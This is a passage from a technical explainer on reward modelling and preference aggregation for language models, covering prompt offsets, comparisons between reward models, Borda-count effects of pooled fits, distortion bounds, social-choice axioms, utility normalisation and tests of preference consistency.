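Their main experiment tested whether training can supply useful offsets. They used HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 in which annotators rated the helpfulness of single responses from 0 to 4. They selected prompts with four rated responses and trained reward models to predict the ratings directly. For the responses to one prompt, let $e_j = r_j - h_j$ be the reward minus the rating. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

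$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second compares the prompt's mean reward $\bar r$ with its mean rating $\bar h$, so it determines the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the model. The first used both parts of the loss. The second did too, but replaced each prompt's mean rating with that of another prompt chosen at random, to check whether any target for the mean would help. The third left out the second part, which left its offsets undetermined, as in a Bradley–Terry model. All three had the same starting weights, training responses and number of updates, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows the averages for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,123 new prompts, with 30% of the responses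 kept.

| Target for a prompt's mean reward | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of the kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| Its own mean rating | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |

The correct means raised the average rating by 0.118 points compared with no means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection would have averaged 2.85, so the correct means increased the reward model's gain over random selection by almost a third. The difference was positive for every seed, and a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters gave a similar result. The model without means was better at ranking responses to the same prompt, so a developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy would have chosen the worse one for this task.

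A second experiment compared the same approach with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, using preference pairs from HelpSteer2. When each model picked the best of four responses to one prompt, the two did about equally well, and the 0.016-point difference could easily be chance. The model with correct means did better by 0.180 points when they selected from the whole pool.

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the offsets, but removing them can lead a reward model to select worse responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra responses, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from the scores of the rated responses. This *centering* preserves the order within every prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.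 Before centering, the selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

The size of each loss depends on how many of the selected responses centering replaced and how much lower the replacements were rated. For the reward model with the largest loss, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, so the overall average fell by $0.5 \cdot (3.31 - 2.65) = 0.33$. Centering selected fewer responses from prompts with mostly good responses and more from prompts with mostly poor ones.

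The offsets of these models therefore contained useful information, even though three of the six had been trained only on pairwise preferences. One likely reason is that the same weights score all prompts. If the network has learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt that a response should address the question, it may also give low scores to all four responses to a prompt when none of them does. In line with this, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, but only −0.03 to 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

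Centering also lowered the share of selected responses that followed precise instructions, by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six models. On a set of news summaries, judged by how much of the important content they contained, centering made selection worse for five of the six models and barely affected the sixth. But these results depend on the ratings differing between prompts. In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in the ratings lay between prompts. In HelpSteer2, almost none did, but 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores still lay between prompts. On data like HelpSteer2, the offsets can't help much with selection and may well hurt. Developers who want training data on every topic may also prefer centering even if it makes selection worse, because raw scores can leave some topics with few examples.

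Cut-offs are just as sensitive to the choice of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each model that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. These cut-offs kept 26% to 35% on the other half, and 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. A developer who moves to a new set of prompts should therefore set the cut-off again using rated examples from that set.

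Selecting responses with higher ratings may not lead to a better language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained models on data selected with and without centering, and two judges preferred neither. The judges were inconsistent when the order of the answers changed, so the test doesn't rule out a difference.

### Comparing and combining reward models

Two reward models can give very different scores and still lead to the same decisions. Under Whitfill and Slocum's condition, they rank all language models the same way if their scores differ only by an offset for each prompt and a positive scaling factor shared by all prompts. In KL-regularised training, doubling a reward model's scores requires doubling $\beta$ to keep the result the same. To measure how much two reward models differ, developers can have both score the same responses, subtract each model's mean score for each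 prompt, and divide by that model's standard deviation over all prompts. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt would hide disagreements about which prompts matter more.

The correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of matched scores can then be turned into a distance,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 if the matched scores agree perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance of this kind in 2020 called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It is designed for tasks with many steps, where developers can change the reward of single steps in certain ways without changing which policy is best. EPIC removes these changes before it computes the correlation. When a task consists of one prompt and one response, they reduce to the prompt offset.

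Suppose two reward models each score two responses to each of two prompts. The two scores differ by 1 on both prompts under the first model, and by 1 and 3 under the second. Both models score the same response higher on each prompt, but $\rho$ is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23. If a change to the language model replaces the better response with the worse one on the first prompt and does the reverse on the second, the total score stays the same under the first reward model ($-1 + 1$) but rises by 2 under the second ($-1 + 3$).

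A distance of zero is reassuring only when the offset cancels. The medical answers scored 2.0 and 1.0, and the poems scored 0.5 and −0.5. The shifted version changed only the poems' scores, to 2.5 and 1.5. After centering, the two sets of scores are identical and their distance is zero, yet they select different responses for the top two. For data selection, developers should therefore compare the selected sets. The distance also depends on the responses used to compute it. Two reward models may agree on ordinary answers but disagree on the unusual ones that a language model produces after long training, so developers should include some of those.

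Developers often combine reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety, by adding up their scores with weights:

$$r(x,y) = w_1\,r_1(x,y) + w_2\,r_2(x,y).$$

The weights are meaningful only when the scores are in the same units. Suppose that, across responses to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5 and safety scores have one of 0.5. One response scores 3 points higher than another on helpfulness but 1.2 points lower on safety. With equal weights of 0.5, the combined score favours the more helpful response by 0.9. If the developers first divide each score by its standard deviation, that response is 0.6 units more helpful and 2.4 units less safe, so the same weights favour the safer one.

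Matching the standard deviations is still only a convention. If nearly all the responses in the sample are safe, the safety scores hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. A better method is to show judges pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer, ask which they prefer overall, and fit the weights to their choices:

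$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(w_1\,\Delta_1 + w_2\,\Delta_2\big),$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences in helpfulness and safety scores. The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is then an exchange rate. If it is 0.2, judges accept a loss of 0.2 safety points for one extra point of helpfulness. If somebody later replaces the helpfulness model with one whose scores are ten times as large, refitting lowers $w_1$ by a factor of ten and the decisions stay the same.

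In a weighted sum, the two models' prompt offsets add up to a single offset, which doesn't affect choices among responses to one prompt. The offsets can affect choices if developers instead use the lower of the two scores, a cautious rule that prevents a high score on one model from making up for a low score on the other. Suppose one response has scores of 3 and 1, and another has 2 and 2. Their lower scores are 1 and 2, so the rule picks the second response. If the first model's offset for this prompt were 3 lower, the scores would be (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and the rule would pick the first. Developers who use this rule therefore need a meaningful zero for both models, such as the score of a response that judges consider barely acceptable for that prompt.

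## Combining the preferences of several people

When a hundred engineers judge the repair plans, developers usually put all the answers into one dataset and fit one set of scores. The fit does not use information about who gave which answer, but it still has to combine the engineers' conflicting answers, and the score equations show how.

### What a pooled fit computes

Suppose the engineers compare every pair of $m$ options $n$ times, and option $i$ wins $W_i$ comparisons in total. At the maximum of the likelihood, the predicted number of wins equals the actual number:

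$$W_i = n \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

We divide by $n$ and add $\tfrac12$ to both sides. Since $\sigma(u_i - u_i) = \tfrac12$, the sum then runs over all the options, including $i$ itself:

$$\frac{W_i}{n} + \frac12 = G(u_i), \qquad G(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma(t - u_j).$$

The function $G$ is the same for every option and increases with $t$, so an option with more wins has a higher score. Every option takes part in $n(m-1)$ comparisons, and its share of wins, $W_i / n(m-1)$, is its *Borda count*. The pooled fit therefore ranks the options by Borda count.

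The proof doesn't assume that the judges agree or that the Bradley–Terry model describes them. A normal prior adds a term to the right-hand side that also rises with $u_i$, so the result still holds. It can fail if the judges compare some pairs more often than others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for data with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the fit, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge had in mind. They illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and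 harms the students who need the money.

A Borda count doesn't always follow the majority, though. Suppose 55 engineers rank three repair plans A, B, C from best to worst, 45 rank them B, C, A, and all of them answer every comparison according to their ranking. Plan A wins 55% of its comparisons against each rival. Plan B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, or 72.5% on average, so the pooled fit puts B first. If C were left out of the fit, A would come first. Choosing B may be a good compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But B would still come first if the 55 engineers valued A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 and the other 45 valued them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Plan A would then have a majority over each rival and the highest average utility, 5.5 against 1 for B.

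### How strong preferences get lost

Now suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B by 2 units and 40% prefer B to A by 10, and that each person answers with Bradley–Terry noise. The pooled choice rate for A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) = 0.6 \cdot 0.881 + 0.4 \cdot 0.00005 \approx 0.53,$$

which gives a fitted gap of $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.11$ in favour of A. The sum of utilities favours B. Among a hundred people, A's supporters would gain $60 \cdot 2 = 120$ units from getting A instead of B, and B's supporters would lose $40 \cdot 10 = 400$.

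The minority could prefer B ten times as strongly without changing the result, because they already choose B almost every time. Strength does affect the result when preferences are weaker. If the majority preferred A by 1 unit instead of 2, they would choose it only 73% of the time, and A's pooled rate would drop to 44%. The fit would give B the higher utility if the majority's preference were below about 1.6 units.

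Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit orders options by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. This condition fails when people disagree more about some options than about others. They also prove that, with hidden context, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average utilities, even from unlimited error-free comparisons. They don't think losing strong preferences is always bad, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

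Their remedy is to train a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$ for response $a$. This is the Thurstone model with unequal variances, except that a neural network supplies the means and variances. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, developers can compute the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses and not from hidden context:

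$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \operatorname{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some judges had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When they merged the two without recording which criterion each judge had used, $r^2$ was 0.53, so the method detected the conflict without a label for it.

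They then used pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data gave the harmful response the higher score for 25% of the prompts. For the version with evenly spaced scores, the rate was 32% when the researchers compared the means of the distributions and 13% when they scored each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution. With the latter method, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

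Scoring by the low end penalizes disagreement, which suits harmful requests but would also mark down a joke that most people love and a few find silly. It also doesn't recover the lost intensities. In the 60–40 example, the comparisons between A and B provide only one number, the rate of 53%, and countless pairs of distributions fit it.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a method can lose. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliable the choices are, and is not the penalty coefficient used in training. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of the utilities to the average utility the method reaches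 with unlimited data.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

An example with $\beta = 10$ shows why. Suppose 4.8% of people value option $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Supporters of $a$ choose it almost every time, and the others choose against it only 52.5% of the time, so overall $a$ wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs are tied too, so every comparison is a coin toss, and no method is likely to find $a$ in a long list of options. Yet $a$ has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other option. The factor of five arises because a utility difference of 1 is 100 times as large as one of 0.01 but moves the choice rate only 20 times as far from 50%.

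The Borda count can have higher distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$ and, for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Choice rate at the largest possible difference | Best guarantee of any method | Proven limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

These figures for the Borda count apply when developers pick the option with the highest fitted score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a penalty also keeps the trained model close to a reference model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example with three responses and $\beta = 10$ again, 0.02% of people value $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Because of its few supporters, $b$ beats $c$ 0.025%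 of the time, while $a$ beats $c$ 0.022% of the time. If almost all the comparisons are against $c$, the fit gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$. If the reference model also hardly ever writes $c$, training can only shift probability between $a$ and $b$, so it shifts probability to $b$, even though the average utility of $a$ is 500 times that of $b$.

This example needs an extreme imbalance, with more than about 20,000 comparisons between $a$ and $c$ for each one between $a$ and $b$. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the pairs come from the reference model, which is closer to common practice.

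*Nash learning from human feedback* does reach $D(\beta)$, the best possible guarantee for average utility, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average in direct comparisons (without the penalty, this is the voting rule called maximal lotteries). But because it fits no scores, it doesn't measure how much better one option is than another, which an agent needs to know to weigh gambles.

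All these bounds describe the worst case, so developers can't use them to measure how much average utility their own method loses. A ratio of average utilities also depends on where zero is, and the bounds assume that everyone's utilities share the same zero and unit. The limit for all methods applies when each person makes only one comparison. If each person makes several, a method could in principle look for patterns within that person's answers, so developers should record which answers came from the same person.

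### Unanimity and majorities

Even without knowing how strong each preference is, developers can check whether the pooled ranking respects the judges' preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* with two conditions from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everybody prefers one option to another, the first ranks higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the reward model does so.

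The pooled fit broke the second condition when it put B first, even though a majority preferred A to B, A to C and B to C. The fit still satisfies Pareto optimality if each option's score can vary independently. But reward models usually compute scores from features, and Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model with fixed features can break both conditions.

A small example of the same kind uses four answers, each with a score for detail and a score for politeness:

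| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of people give detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 3, while the other 40% want short answers and give detail a weight of −1 and politeness a weight of 0. The majority ranks the options P, Q, S, R. Everybody prefers S to R, the first group because S is more polite and the second because it is less detailed. If the judges compare all pairs equally often and answer without error, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.19 for detail and 0.13 for politeness. These weights give S a utility of −0.0012 and R a utility of 0, so the fitted model ranks R above S even though everybody prefers S.

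If each option's score could be set freely, S would score far higher than R, because S wins 60% of its comparisons and R wins 27%. But S and R have nearly the same features, so the linear model has to give them nearly the same score, and which one scores higher depends largely on comparisons with P and Q. The theorem covers every convex loss of the usual kind, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a similar one doesn't help. The harm in this example is small because the two scores are almost equal. A network that also learns its features could separate R from S, and the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

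Ge and colleagues first try a loss that counts only which option the majority prefers in each pair. It satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule based on majorities alone can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their second proposal, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, satisfies both. It works as follows:

1. Count how many other options each option beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
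2. Rule out every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. Among the options that some linear reward function can still put first, give first place to the one with the highest Copeland score.
4. Fill the second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue to the end of the list.

A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of linear programs. The rule requires the majority's preference on every pair and a list of which preferences are unanimous, and developers would have to estimate both from samples. It also yields only a ranking, and many sets of weights produce the same ranking, so it doesn't determine the sizes of the differences in utility. In later work, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to examine what is lost by imposing the two conditions, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based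 Rules* (2026) studies the conditions in a setting where options have distances from each other.

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more options. It states that no rule can turn every possible collection of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while respecting unanimity, ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoiding making one person a dictator. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes this theorem as the start of social choice theory. One way around the theorem is to use the strength of people's preferences as well as their rankings, but this works only if developers can compare strengths between people.

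### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Comparing the totals, 400 for B against 120 for A, is valid only if a unit means the same in both groups. If these utilities come from choice frequencies, the 40% who prefer B may have larger utilities only because they judge more carefully. Suppose the noise in their choices is a fifth as large as in the others' choices. Their preference of 10 units is then only as strong as the majority's preference of 2 units, and A has the higher total, 120 against 80.

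The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it as *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a modern statement. Suppose that every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so do the preferences of society, or of whoever decides on its behalf. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries if everybody is, and prefers the first if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the second. Then for any lottery $p$,

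$$v_0(p) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(p) + c, \qquad w_i > 0,$$

where $v_0$ is society's expected utility and $v_i$ is person $i$'s. The weights are unique for given utility functions if, for each person, there is some pair of lotteries between which everybody else is indifferent and that person is not.

To sketch the proof, suppose two lotteries give everybody the same expected utility. Society must then be indifferent between them, so $v_0$ depends only on $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages their expected utilities, both for each person and for society. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the unanimity condition makes the weights positive.

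The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Doubling all of person 1's utilities doesn't change their preferences, but $w_1$ must then be halved to keep society's choices the same. An agent that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity still gives each person some weight, whether or not its developers chose it.

Scholars also dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, which requires maximising total well-being. Karni and Weymark describe an objection by Amartya Sen, later formalised by Weymark. It rests on a point that Baccelli and Mongin also make, that choices between gambles don't show that the utilities measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* attributes a similar worry to the philosopher John Broome, who calls it the standard objection. The objection matters less to a developer who only wants a consistent rule for choosing between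 gambles, but that developer still needs a way to set the weights.

### Two ways to set a common unit

Developers can set the weights by rescaling each person's utilities before adding them. *Range normalisation* makes the difference in utility between each person's best and worst options equal to 1. *Variance normalisation* makes the variance of each person's utilities over the list of options equal to 1.

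Suppose person 1 assigns plans A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and person 2 assigns them 0, 1 and 0.5. Both people's utilities already have a range of 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged, and A and B tie with a total of 1 each. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (0.471 for person 1 and 0.408 for person 2) raises person 1's utility for A to 2.12 and person 2's utility for B to 2.45, so B wins. Person 2 gains influence because their utility for C lies midway between the other two, which lowers their variance without changing their range.

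We now add a fourth plan, D, worth 0 to person 1 and −1 to person 2. The table shows the totals after normalisation, without shifting anyone's zero.

| Plans on the list | Method | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Range | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | | A and B tie |
| A, B, C | Variance | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 | | B |
| A, B, C, D | Range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | A |
| A, B, C, D | Variance | 2.31 | 1.35 | 0.68 | −1.35 | A |

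Nobody would choose D, yet its presence makes A the winner under both methods. Person 2's dislike of D widens the spread of their utilities, so normalisation shrinks the difference between their utilities for A and B. Person 2 can avoid this by falsely claiming that D is worth 0 to them, which restores the tie between A and B under range normalisation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes more generally that, among normalisations that respect unanimity, only those that make one person a dictator are immune to lying or independent of irrelevant alternatives.

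*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that normalising separately within each decision can also produce cycles, in which the method picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The paper recommends normalising each scale once, using its expected variance over all the decisions that might come up. For the repair agent, developers could fix a broad list of plans in advance, normalise each engineer's utilities on that list, and keep the resulting units whenever a plan, even a bad one, becomes available or drops out. The choice of list would still affect how much influence each engineer has.

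The paper argues that variance normalisation is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". Karni and Weymark instead defend range normalisation. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by how much it improves their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst, as in a standard gamble. They require society to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement leads to an unweighted sum of everyone's utilities, with each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

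Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure of strength is a moral assumption and treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. Variance normalisation makes a similar assumption, as does dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. Under both methods, an engineer who merely prefers one colour scheme for the status page counts about as much as one who would lose their job under one of the plans. Developers may reasonably use such a rule to give people equal influence, but they shouldn't present the totals as measurements of welfare.

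### Adding up, or putting the worst-off first

When people's utilities share a common unit, their sum gives full weight to a large loss for a few people, which the pooled fit did not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports conditions under which the best single policy for several types of user maximises their average reward. Finding this policy may require knowing each judge's type, which datasets often omit.

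One objection to summing utilities is that people can exaggerate. A group that expects to lose can report utilities ten times as large and so gain more weight in a raw sum. A 2026 survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, treats this as a problem of designing rules that make honesty people's best strategy, and lists recent work on such rules. People can also manipulate pooled comparisons by misreporting their rankings. The 55 engineers who ranked the plans A, B, C could claim to rank them A, C, B. Plan B would then win only 45% of its comparisons and C would win 50%, so A would come first with 55%. Exaggeration is therefore a reason to check reported intensities against later behaviour or choices that require giving something up, but not to prefer the ordinary pooled fit.

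Another objection to adding up utilities is that the sum doesn't depend on who bears the losses. Suppose plan X gives two groups of equal size utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and plan Y gives them 0.5 and 0.4. X has the higher sum, 1.1 to 0.9, but the worse-off group does better under Y. A developer who wants to protect that group could choose the plan with the highest minimum utility. A version of this rule, *leximin*, breaks ties between the worst-off by comparing the next worst-off. A milder rule gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off, for example by adding up the logarithms of the utilities, which ranks plans by the product of their utilities. Y also ranks higher under this rule, because $0.5 \cdot 0.4 = 0.20$ exceeds $0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.18$. X ranks higher if square roots are added instead, so developers have to decide how much priority to give the worse-off.

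These rules need comparable levels as well as comparable differences. If the second group's utilities were 0.7 and 0.9 instead of 0.2 and 0.4, every difference would be the same, but the minimum would favour X. Ordinary comparisons would be the same in both cases. Choosing the option with the highest minimum can also mean giving up a large benefit for nearly everyone for a tiny gain to one group. And when there are many small groups, one may have the lowest estimated utility only because its estimate is noisy.

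*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each group's average utility with the highest average that group could get from any single mixture of responses. Its method extends Nash learning to overlapping groups such as "beginners" and "doctors". It keeps one mixture per group, combines the mixtures for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most $D(\beta)$, the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population.

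The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best fixed mixture would have given it 28% more utility than ordinary Nash learning did. This is evidence that group information helps when tastes differ, but four coffees are a much easier case than open-ended answers.

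### Keeping several reward functions

Much of the gain in that experiment comes from being able to give different people different things. In a simple case from Brodkey and colleagues, two equally common types of user value two responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any fixed mixture of the two responses gives an average utility of 0.5, but a system that knows each user's type can give everybody their favourite and raise the average to 1. In the 60–40 example, such a system would give A to the first group and B to the second, without needing to compare the 2 units with the 10.

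*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes two ways to build such systems. Developers can train one reward model for each segment of the population, or give each person their own. Most people supply too few comparisons for a separate model, so the personal rewards usually share a few components:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, r_k(x,y).$$

The components $r_k$ might roughly correspond to detail, politeness or caution, and a few comparisons can then be enough to estimate person $i$'s weights $\alpha_{ik}$. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), one such method, PReF, also chooses which questions to ask the person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which developers know neither who gave each answer nor what the judges were trying to achieve.

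With ten overlapping groups, there can be up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of memberships, and splitting the data to fit each one separately would leave many with hardly any answers. The method by Brodkey and colleagues doesn't split the data this way. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the share of users in the smallest group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the limit on distortion is no better than for a single population.

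Separate reward functions can't settle a decision that affects everyone. The company can write each customer a different notice about the outage, but its agent can carry out only one repair plan. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state both how a system should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. To choose the repair plan, somebody has to weigh the groups against each other. The units of their separate Bradley–Terry fits are a poor basis for this because each group's unit depends on how noisy that group's choices are.

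The separate fits are still useful for such a decision, because developers can use them to compute how much the answer depends on the weights. In the 60–40 example, B has the higher total if one unit of the minority's utility is worth more than 0.3 units of the majority's, since $40 \cdot 10 \cdot 0.3 = 120$. The pooled gap of 0.11 does not show this threshold. People who disagree about the exchange rate may well agree that it is above 0.3, and then they can choose B without settling on an exact rate.

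## Testing whether one scale fits the judgments

A fitting program returns a score for every option even when no scale fits the judgments. It could return the same scores for two judges of the outage notices even if only one judge's answers fit the Bradley–Terry model, so developers have to test the fit separately. The weakest tests check only whether a judge's choices are consistent with some ordering of the options, and the strongest check whether different kinds of question give the same differences in utility.

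### Cycles

A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a preference cycle. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C.

Mazeika and colleagues drew groups of three outcomes (triads) at random and measured how often a language model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell as models grew, to below 1% for the largest models of early 2025. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triads, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

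Cycle rates depend on how developers count. If they take one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is

$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} + p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that the judge picks A over B. The engineers' percentages for the repair plans (73%, 88% and 95%) fit the Bradley–Terry model, yet single answers drawn at those rates form a cycle 6% of the time. Majorities of ten answers would almost never do so. The choice of options matters too. Random triads from a list that runs from pet parrots to disasters are mostly easy, while options of nearly equal utility produce more cycles. And a list of 500 outcomes contains 20.7 million triads, so even a rate of 1% means about 200,000 cycles.

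Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They took short descriptions of wrongdoing from an earlier study and arranged them in sets of seven, one for each of seven moral principles such as fairness or loyalty. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse, and read the probability of each answer from the model's output. Five models, six sets and two orders of presentation gave 60 tests. In 36 of them, the more probable answers put all seven acts in a single order. In only 8 of those 36, the model also chose in line with that order at least 90% of the time for every pair.

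A 40% failure rate and a 1% cycle rate differ less than they appear to, because a set of seven options contains 35 triads and fails the test if even one is a cycle. If each triad independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of the sets would fail.

Position bias may explain some of the failures, because Wasson and colleagues tested each order of presentation separately. In the moral judgments, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and coming first adds 1.5 to an option's utility. If A comes first in both of its pairs and B comes first against C, then A beats B by 1.5 to 1, B beats C by 2.5 to 2, and C beats A by 2 to 1.5. Averaging the choice probabilities over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes this kind of cycle.

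Averaging over different material can hide real inconsistency, though. When the researchers averaged all twelve tests of each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. Developers should therefore average over the order of presentation first, test each set of options, and only then combine the sets.

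### Strong stochastic transitivity

A judge without cycles can still give percentages that fit no Bradley–Terry scale. *Strong stochastic transitivity* is a stricter condition. If the judge picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If C scores above B and B scores above A, then C's lead over A is the sum of C's lead over B and B's lead over A. The sum is at least as large as either part, so people should choose C over A at least as often as they choose C over B or B over A. This holds for any model in which the choice frequency is a fixed increasing function of the difference in scores. Of the engineers, 73% prefer B to A and 88% prefer C to B, so at least 88% should prefer C to A. If only 80% did, there would be no cycle, but no such model would fit.

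Chawla and colleagues measure the violations by the average shortfall:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big).$$

Here $T$ is the set of all triads, with the options in each ordered from highest to lowest Borda count. The judge whose answers about the outage notices were 80%, 70% and 90% has a shortfall of 0, and the judge whose answers were 100%, 90% and 70% has a shortfall of 0.3.

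Chance alone produces some shortfall when each percentage comes from a few answers. The researchers estimate how much in four steps:

1. They compute each option's Borda count.
2. They fit the increasing curve that best predicts the choice frequencies from the differences in Borda count, and make it pass through 50% at a difference of zero.
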